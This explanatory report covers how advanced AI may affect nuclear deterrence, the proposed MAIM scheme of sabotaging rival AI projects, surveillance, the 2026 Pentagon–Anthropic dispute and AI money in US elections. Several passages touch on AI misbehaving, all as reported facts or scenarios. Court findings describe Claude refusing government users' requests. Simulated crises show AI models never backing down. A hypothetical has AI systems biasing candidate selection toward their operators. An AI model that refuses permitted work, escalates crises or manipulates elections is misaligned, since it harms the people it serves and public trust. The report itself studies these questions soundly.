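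Mobile launchers are probably easier for AI to find than submarines, because states already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study. If AI narrowed the area where a launcher might be, the attacker would need fewer warheads to destroy it. The defender could widen that area again by putting nets over roads, building decoy trucks or driving the launchers faster.

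One side has sometimes gained an advantage. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Pimpale also cites a secret 1983 US study, which found that a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos under generous assumptions. The United States was never confident enough in such an attack to launch one, and AI would have to provide that confidence without a realistic test.

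### Intercepting what survives

An attacker with good missile defence would not have to destroy every enemy weapon, because it could intercept the few that survived. Pimpale puts the present US system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting. If one surviving submarine launched 200 warheads and each interceptor was fired at a different one, the system would stop about 24.

Pimpale thinks AI could make thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 orbiting ones affordable. The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, building more missiles is cheaper than defending against them. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, defence becomes cheaper. At these illustrative prices,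 100,000 interceptors would cost $1 trillion without AI and $10 billion with it, before launch costs.

But most orbiting interceptors would be over other parts of the Earth when a missile took off, so a defender would need many for each missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that it would take more than 1,600 to stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18 reliably, which would cost $160 million at $100,000 each. By this estimate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles fired together from one area, but far fewer of the modern missiles that burn out sooner.

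Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a US missile defense system that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. Even if AI made such a system cheap, the builder would still need factories, rockets and launch sites. The Trump administration's optimistic estimate is that its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, will take three years to build. The rival could see the launches and use the time to build more warheads or other ways of delivering them. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that a missile shield could not stop, and a state could also smuggle in a bomb, much as Ukraine smuggled its drones.

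### How much damage would deter an attacker

Many nuclear theorists think destroying only part of an enemy's arsenal is of little use. If AI helped the United States destroy 90% of Russia's weapons, the remaining 10% could still devastate American cities. But US policy has long followed the view that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. Under that policy, an AI lead could make US threats more credible well before it made retaliation impossible.

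Pimpale thinks more precise missiles could also make leaders more willing to attack. Such missiles could destroy a silo with smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. In a discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author suggests that leaders might take greater risks with their own civilians once machines had replaced those civilians in the economy. Such leaders would then be more dangerous to other countries as well.

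Both possibilities depend on a leader believing that the system will work. Lalwani imagines someone telling the US president that AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would still have to decide whether to risk the country on that claim. China's countermeasures might have deceived the AI, and nobody could test the claim with a small attack first.

### Invention, adoption and defence

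The danger depends on whether the leader can put new weapons into service before its rivals adapt. Armed forces usually adopt technology more slowly than companies invent it, because they have to test it, train people and change their plans. Pimpale estimates that breaking nuclear deterrence would take two to five years after a country gained a sufficient lead in AI. If the United States kept its present lead of about seven months, China would have similar AI long before the United States could break deterrence. *The Manhattan Trap* also predicts that rivals will keep up militarily if technology spreads gradually, as it did in the Industrial Revolution.

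A much faster acceleration could leave them too little time. Some improvements would also be hard for a rival to notice. New satellites are visible, but an intelligence agency could secretly use better AI to analyse the images it already has. Winter-Levy accepts that this could create periods when a rival's weapons were unusually vulnerable.

Defenders can use AI too. A model that can find flaws in a network can also help the network's owner repair them, and AI can help design decoys as well as detect them. Defenders can also manage with less advanced AI than attackers need, because an attacker must be almost certain of success while a defender only has to create doubt. Pimpale counters that the leader could keep improving its methods faster than a weaker state could respond.

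*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* offers a plausible compromise between these views. It predicts that nuclear weapons will give states time, which mainly helps those that can develop or deploy advanced AI. China could probably use the time to protect its deterrent. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little domestic AI industry, and might eventually fall so far behind economically that its weapons were its only source of influence. Smaller nuclear states would be more vulnerable because they have fewer warheads and rely more on foreign suppliers.

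Even if deterrence survives, protecting it could make an accidental war more likely. A government that fears its weapons are vulnerable might build more of them, let lower-ranking officers launch them or prepare to fire on the first warning. It might take these steps even if it were wrong to think a rival was about to gain an advantage.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A government that expects to lose its deterrent might instead attack the AI project responsible. Such a government would fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling", in which a rival uses its AI advantage to undermine the country's survival. In 2025, AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed turning this fear into a form of deterrence that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

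Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that each major power watch its rivals' AI projects and threaten to disable any that seemed likely to give one country dominance. A country could start by secretly corrupting a rival's training run and, if that failed, damage the data centre. Knowing this, no country would make an open bid for dominance. To keep the arrangement stable, the three wanted governments to place data centres far from cities, let rivals see more of what happens inside them, and explain in advance how they would escalate.

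As AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains, MAIM relies mainly on sabotaging a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies mainly on retaliation. A nuclear power can still respond after missiles have landed, but a saboteur has to know how far the rival has got in order to act in time. That can be hard to see from outside, because a new training method may bring a large improvement without visibly changing the data center or its power supply.

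The saboteur also needs to know what level of progress should trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says there must be a level that outsiders can monitor and still interrupt in time. Suppose sabotage works only before a certain date, and a government can estimate that date to within six months either way. To be sure of acting in time, it must attack when its best estimate is that six months remain, even though a full year may remain. At that point, the project might look much like an ordinary commercial one.

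The victim might treat the attack as an act of war. Pimpale expects strikes on data centres or researchers to start wars, and thinks milder sabotage would work only if it came early. Once a government has a sufficiently capable model, damaging the computers that trained it may achieve little, especially if copies exist elsewhere. Wildeford also doubts the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites it as an example of the hype about military AI.

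Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. If they are right, governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone develops a doctrine for it, so they have good reason to agree on warnings and limits. The argument gives less reason to expect the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, because governments may disagree about when a project has become intolerable.

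### Talks between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to start what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Negotiators from both countries had discussed AI alongside trade shortly before, China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

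The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. On 10 November, ahead of another Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology.

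An alert channel could reduce some of the dangers of sabotage. If a faulty AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, US officials could explain what had happened before Beijing took it for an attack. But none of the aims Bessent described would limit computing power, satellites or interceptors, or let inspectors into data centres. Bessent said the two countries would keep competing, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

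Rivals might agree on a more specific subject, nuclear command. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, nuclear states have not held sustained discussions about how each would keep humans in control of launches. It recommends that the major nuclear states start with a formal commitment. The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, describes simulated crises in which three AI models never chose to withdraw or compromise under acute pressure. Simulations may be a poor guide to a real crisis, but governments can keep such models away from launch decisions without giving up a lead in AI.

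Limits on the weapons themselves would be harder to negotiate. Pimpale observes that arms-control treaties have worked only where they burdened both sides about equally, and that a country with a large lead would have no reason to sign. But Pimpale is unsure whether the United States or China will be ahead in the mid-2030s. While the gap is only months, either government could end up needing a treaty's protection.

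## Why a government might give up privacy and pluralism

A government may give up privacy and pluralism without bad intent. If it fears falling behind in AI, it may start to see its own courts, privacy laws and independent companies as obstacles. It may also remove them because a frightened public wants protection from dangerous technology. A ministry that automates its work to save money may dismiss the officials who would have objected to an abuse. A ruler may also remove these checks with bad intent, to control his opponents.

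### Motives and pressures

A ruler determined to stay in office against his citizens' wishes would want surveillance even if his country had no foreign rivals and no terrorists. Chinese police forces have bought facial recognition after protests, which fits this motive.

Rivalry can also lead two governments to give up privacy when both would prefer to respect it. Suppose each could let its armed forces and spies use all its citizens' data. A government that did this would take 3 units of strength from the other, but its own citizens would lose 2 units of privacy. The table shows the first government's result.

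| | Rival keeps its limits | Rival drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its limits | 0 | −3 |
| Government drops its limits | +1 | −2 |

The government is better off dropping its limits whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up at −2 when both could have had 0. They could agree to keep their limits, but checking what an intelligence agency does with its files is harder than counting missiles.

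The trap depends on how much strength the data would add. If the gain were 1 unit and the loss of privacy 2 units, each government would do better by keeping its limits. A governing bloc may misjudge this, because its generals have reason to exaggerate the gain and its citizens bear most of the loss.

A government may weaken pluralism without intending to when it automates public services. Officials who replace benefit clerks with software may only want to save money, but a later minister could use the software to stop payments to opposition supporters.

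In practice these reasons overlap. A ruler who wants control can claim to be worried about rivals or terrorists, and well-meaning officials may build a surveillance system that such a ruler later inherits. Limits on surveillance therefore have to work even when the people asking for an exception are sincere.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that surveillance might be necessary for protection. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mostly by luck. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large facilities, but nobody knew that in advance. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an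 electric current through metal placed between sheets of glass. A few people in any large population would use such a bomb, whatever the consequences for themselves.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He lists three features of the present world that leave it exposed: states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can make states solve common problems, and people have very diverse motives.

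One remedy Bostrom discusses is preventive policing so thorough that hardly anyone could prepare an attack unnoticed. In an extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers review whatever it flags. Bostrom does not recommend this and acknowledges that a government could abuse it.

The argument can justify almost unlimited surveillance, because an official could honestly ask for more as long as the police might miss an attempt. Suppose 100 people a year would try to use such a weapon, and the police have a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds each year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To reduce that to 1%, the police would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

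Restricting access to the weapon works better in this example. If only one person a year could get the necessary materials, the original 99% would already reduce the risk to 1%. A government might do this by controlling a few suppliers, without watching everybody else. Bostrom's hypothesis is a reason for mass surveillance only where access is too hard to restrict.

Surveillance in one country would also do little to stop an attacker in another. A bloc that accepted the argument for surveillance would therefore want similar monitoring abroad, and might use its lead in AI to impose it. Surveillance adopted for protection at home could then give the bloc more power over other states as well.

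### A contract for "all lawful uses"

The 2026 dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic began with a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and a version for national security work since March 2025. The terms for the Pentagon permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could select and attack a target by itself.

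These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The Pentagon was content with this arrangement for some time. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law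 "was not written to address".

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. In his memorandum, he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

### What US agencies can buy

The market for personal data is the clearest example of Amodei's point about the law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. For decades, courts held that people lose most of this protection for records they hand to a company, such as a bank. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court ruled that the government generally needs one for records this revealing.

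*Carpenter* concerned records that the government had forced a phone company to hand over, and did not address records that the government buys. In a 2021 memorandum to Congress, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency said it did not think the ruling required a warrant for commercially available data. The agency had bought phone location data and searched the U.S. portion five times in two and a half years.

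The Stored Communications Act of 1986 leaves a similar gap. It forbids phone and internet companies to give customers' records to the government without legal process, with some exceptions, but it does not cover data brokers, which collect information from apps, advertisers and other companies. An app can therefore pass a user's location to a broker, which can sell it to an agency that would have needed a court order to get the same information from a phone company.

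Agencies must still follow other rules, including privacy law and guidelines that the attorney general approves for intelligence work. The Director of National Intelligence added safeguards for particularly sensitive purchases in 2024, but a later director can change these without a vote in Congress. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

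The gap mattered less when an agency had to pay analysts to study the data it bought. With AI, an agency could combine millions of people's movements, purchases and contacts into individual profiles, possibly without breaking any law. "All lawful uses" could therefore include much of what Anthropic meant by mass surveillance. This does not show that the Pentagon planned such surveillance.

### Two designations and two rulings

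Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

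The next afternoon, Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments such as the Pentagon would have up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated the company under two laws. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That same day, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

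Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws provide for different ones.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Also extracting data, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September (2–1) |

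Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had also denied the company a fair chance to respond before the penalties took effect. The law on adversaries was meant to address covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government's evidence was weak. Michael warned in a four-page memorandum, written one business day after Hegseth's order, that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that claim in court because Anthropic has no access to the model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order to contractors to end all business with the company.

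Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she said the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Her final order still cancelled the designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing the February orders, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court reasoned that the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have the court interfere with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld the designation in September.

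In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, and that the exclusion did not violate the company's freedom of speech.

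The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the two laws differ. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to WPXI's *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute*.

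The two courts drew different conclusions from similar facts. One refusal occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. The California court noted that Anthropic had helped to fix the problem and found no sign that the agency blamed the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough for the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Any AI developer could do that, and the government had accepted in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models.

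The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Other agencies can still use Claude, and contractors can still use it in their other work. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government might now use the same law against other US suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans.

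Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. It argued that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

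### Who should set the limits

The government's case begins with the fact that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws that limit the armed forces, while nobody elected Amodei. On this view, if a company forbids an operation that the law permits, a private rule has replaced a public one. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

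This argument applies whoever is president. Someone who welcomes Anthropic's limits on surveillance might be appalled if another company refused to let the army use its AI to defend an ally. A new owner can also change a company's rules, and an army with several suppliers might have to follow several sets of rules at once.

There is also a practical case. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander under attack cannot wait for an answer. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but officers need to know whether it objects before they plan an operation.

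Anthropic argues that refusing to sell something is not a veto. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and it offered several times to help replace Claude. Hegseth said he had other suppliers. A developer also knows its model's weaknesses and has good reason to refuse uses in which it expects the model to fail. The word "lawful" is less of a safeguard than it seems, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret. The people under surveillance may therefore never learn that they have something to challenge.

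The government's argument is weak while several companies sell comparable models. It would be strong if one company had exclusive access to something the country needed, because a few executives could then decide which wars a democracy was able to fight. In early 2026, the Pentagon had other suppliers, so its argument justified buying from one of them but not telling thousands of contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

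But a company's own restrictions are a poor substitute for law. According to Hegseth, other suppliers did not object to the uses Anthropic refused. Once the Pentagon switched to one of them, Anthropic's prohibitions no longer protected anyone. If Congress restricted purchases of personal data and set rules for autonomous weapons, every supplier would face the same limits, chosen by elected representatives.

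### Bremmer's curve

Governments may also give up pluralism because they come to believe that closed systems work better. In *The J Curve* (2006), the political scientist Ian Bremmer plotted countries' stability against their openness. On his curve, very closed states are fairly stable but become less so as they open up, because people can organise before courts and elections are strong enough to settle their disputes. Countries that get through this period become more stable than closed states. Bremmer has since argued that AI may make closed systems more stable than open ones.

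For that to happen, AI would have to strengthen closed systems, weaken open ones, or both. There is better evidence that it strengthens closed ones. Facial recognition seems to have reduced protest in China, and *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) found that digital surveillance led Chinese county governments to arrest more political activists. This supports Bremmer on stability, but those governments also spent more on public security and provided fewer public goods. A ruler who is safer from protesters can also still be overthrown by his own generals.

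It is less clear that AI weakens open systems. Large numbers of persuasive falsehoods could make elections harder to trust, but most of the effect in the persuasion experiments wore off within months, and competing parties can answer each other's claims.

Democracies also use AI surveillance widely. Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found it in at least 75 of 176 countries, including about 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. These figures record only whether a country had the technology. Rich countries can more easily afford it, and many are democracies, so the figures do not show that democracies are more repressive.

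*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import Chinese facial recognition, particularly in years of unrest. Their AI imports from the United States showed no such pattern. Institutions also tended to deteriorate in countries that imported the Chinese systems, although governments may have imported them because they were already turning on their opponents. How a government uses surveillance therefore seems to depend heavily on the institutions it already has.

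### What pluralism is worth

The practical case for pluralism is that it makes a country stronger. If it does, the figure of 3 units of strength in the rivalry example is too high, because a government that removed its critics would also lose some strength.

A government that gives up pluralism makes its own mistakes harder to correct. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported huge harvests while tens of millions of people starved, and no newspaper or opposition party could say so. Open criticism is good at exposing sudden disasters, but democracies tolerate other failures for a long time. Sen noted that India had far more everyday hunger than China in later decades. The Anthropic case is a small example of open criticism correcting a mistake. The Pentagon had claimed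 that the company could switch off Claude, and it dropped the claim only after having to defend it in court.

Surveillance also damages trust. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared neighbouring parts of East Germany with different numbers of Stasi informers. Long after reunification, people in the more heavily watched places trusted each other and public institutions less. They also earned less and were more often unemployed. Cameras may do less damage than informers, who were often friends or colleagues, so AI surveillance might not cause the same harm.

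Open societies have attracted talent as well, though their advantage is shrinking. According to MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, institutions in the United States employed 59% of leading AI researchers in 2019, and those in China employed 11%. By 2022, the US share had fallen to 42% and China's had risen to 28%. Many researchers move for money or stay near their families, so freedom explains only part of where they work. But it does matter to some of them. For example, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic against the Pentagon.

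Finally, a government's promises are more believable when courts can restrain it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the English Crown could borrow far more after 1688 because Parliament could stop it from cheating its lenders. The Crown's debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. Later historians have pointed out that interest rates stayed high for decades, so lenders were slower to trust the new arrangement than the rise in debt suggests. AI companies face a similar problem when they sell to a government that may punish them for disagreeing. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared being penalized without findings or a hearing. Some suppliers may obey, but others may keep their best work away from the government.

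AI could weaken much of the case for pluralism. A country that automates research needs fewer talented people, and one that automates production depends less on trust between workers. Error correction would remain valuable, because a government relying on AI can still be wrong and may act on its mistakes faster. But the benefits of pluralism mostly go to the country over many years, and a leader who expects to lose the next election may prefer governing a weaker country to leaving office.

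### Checking DNA orders without reading them

Security and privacy do not always conflict. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, and someone could use such DNA to build a dangerous virus. The companies can check orders against a list of hazardous sequences, but customers want to keep their research secret, and publishing the list would show attackers what to make. SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service, uses cryptography to keep both the orders and the list private.

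In simplified form, the customer's software cuts the order into short fragments and turns each fragment x into a number, H(x). It raises H(x) to a random secret power r and sends off the result, which reveals nothing about x. Servers holding a secret key k raise this number to the power k and return it. The customer's software then removes r:

(H(x)ʳ)ᵏ = H(x)ʳᵏ, and (H(x)ʳᵏ)^(1/r) = H(x)ᵏ

The hazard list contains only numbers that the servers have disguised with the same key, k. If H(x)ᵏ matches one of them, the fragment is on the list. The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to find r or k. Several servers each hold part of k, so no single operator can use it to test guesses about a customer's order.

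This kind of screening reduces the number of people who can obtain a weapon, and in the example of 100 attackers that reduction did more than extra policing. But screening protects only against hazards that someone has already listed, and only if suppliers use it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins so that existing screening software missed many of them. An update caught most of the redesigned toxins, but not all. An attacker could also buy from a supplier that does not screen, or make the DNA on a benchtop machine.

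The method works for precise questions, such as whether an order contains a listed sequence, but it can't be used to determine whether two friends are planning an attack. Governments are tempted to read everyone's messages to answer questions of that second kind.

The list can also be misused. In 2021, Apple proposed a related technique to check photographs on customers' devices against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Critics warned that governments could demand that Apple add political images to it, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. Customers could not have seen what was on Apple's list, and the DNA list also has to stay secret, so customers must rely on independent inspectors to check that it contains only genuine hazards.

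## Which groups and which AI systems favour one bloc

A government that gives up privacy or pluralism for an AI lead will meet less resistance if many people gain from that lead. An AI-aligned constituency is a group whose income, security, beliefs or attachments give it a stake in AI's advance. It might be investors in chip companies, officers who want better weapons or patients who hope for new drugs. Such a group can become part of a ruler's winning coalition in a democracy or a one-party state.

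Political success can make a group larger. Suppose an AI company supports a party that promises quick permits for data centres. If the party wins and keeps its promise, the company builds more data centres, and builders, suppliers and shareholders come to depend on the policy. At the next election, the party has more supporters and the company has more money to give. Government contracts or protection from foreign competitors could have the same effect. A state can also win support abroad, because foreign firms that rely on its chips have reason to lobby their own governments to stay on good terms with it.

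Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups often win such contests. Suppose lighter rules save ten AI companies $100 million each and cost 100 million households $20 each. The households lose $2 billion, twice what the companies gain, but hardly anyone will campaign over $20. The companies' advantage shrinks when the burden falls heavily on a few people, such as the neighbours of a data centre, because they too have reason to organise.

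More capable AI could strengthen the cycle. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that money is hard to turn into human work, since people have particular skills and dislike some tasks. A rich donor with capable AI could pay for more copies of it. In one scenario she describes, elections continue, but parties choose candidates with the help of AI systems, which are biased towards candidates who approve of the companies running the systems. Hadshar says she would not be very concerned about extreme power concentration if AI stayed at its present level.

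### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In the US elections of November 2026, AI companies, executives and investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on an election if they do not coordinate with a candidate. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules instead of state AI laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Its main opponent, Public First, wants stricter rules and got half of its $80 million from Anthropic.

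The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Public First supplied its own spending figure, and two races involving Leading the Future were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
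| Candidates elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Voters often could not tell who was trying to persuade them. Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-funded groups with generic names ran advertisements that did not mention AI.

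The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost, but the victory cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million amid strong objections from OpenAI employees. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

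Political spending did not reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Public First also ran advertisements for him because he seemed to oppose a federal override of state AI laws. Donalds eventually backed state rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, after 35 elections, AI companies had got very little in return for their spending.

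An industry that wants few rules may not need many reliable allies, though. A federal AI law needs a majority in the House of Representatives, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so a determined minority can weaken or stop one. These requirements also hinder the industry, since only Congress can pass the federal framework that Leading the Future wants in place of state laws.

The AI industry as a whole gives to both parties. Citation Needed, which tracks political donations, lists $108,887 in direct contributions from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* quotes a person familiar with Trump's thinking, who told NBC News that Leading the Future's hiring of a Democratic strategist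 was "a slap in the face". Some individual donors are more partisan. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). A company that gives to both parties keeps its access whoever wins, but neither party can count on it as part of its coalition.

Commercial interests also affect the side that favours regulation. In 2024, Anthropic objected to parts of a Californian safety bill that would have constrained developers before any harm occurred, according to Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026). A company can sincerely want safety rules and still prefer rules that cost its competitors more.

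### Contractors, workers and neighbours

Defence contractors have a more direct interest in one bloc's success than most AI companies do, because they sell mainly to their own government and its allies, and earn more when those governments feel threatened. A chip designer can profit from both sides of a rivalry, as Nvidia hopes to do by selling in China. In August 2025, the US Army signed an agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years with Palantir, which makes the Maven system. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale supports Leading the Future. But contractors compete for the same budget, and a supplier can fall out with its own government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

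Workers have more reason to fear AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that in June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, while only 5% expected it to increase them. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. These workers could become a constituency for slowing AI down, but some may also gain from it. An electrician may earn well wiring data centres, and a clerk whom AI might replace may own shares in AI companies through a pension fund.

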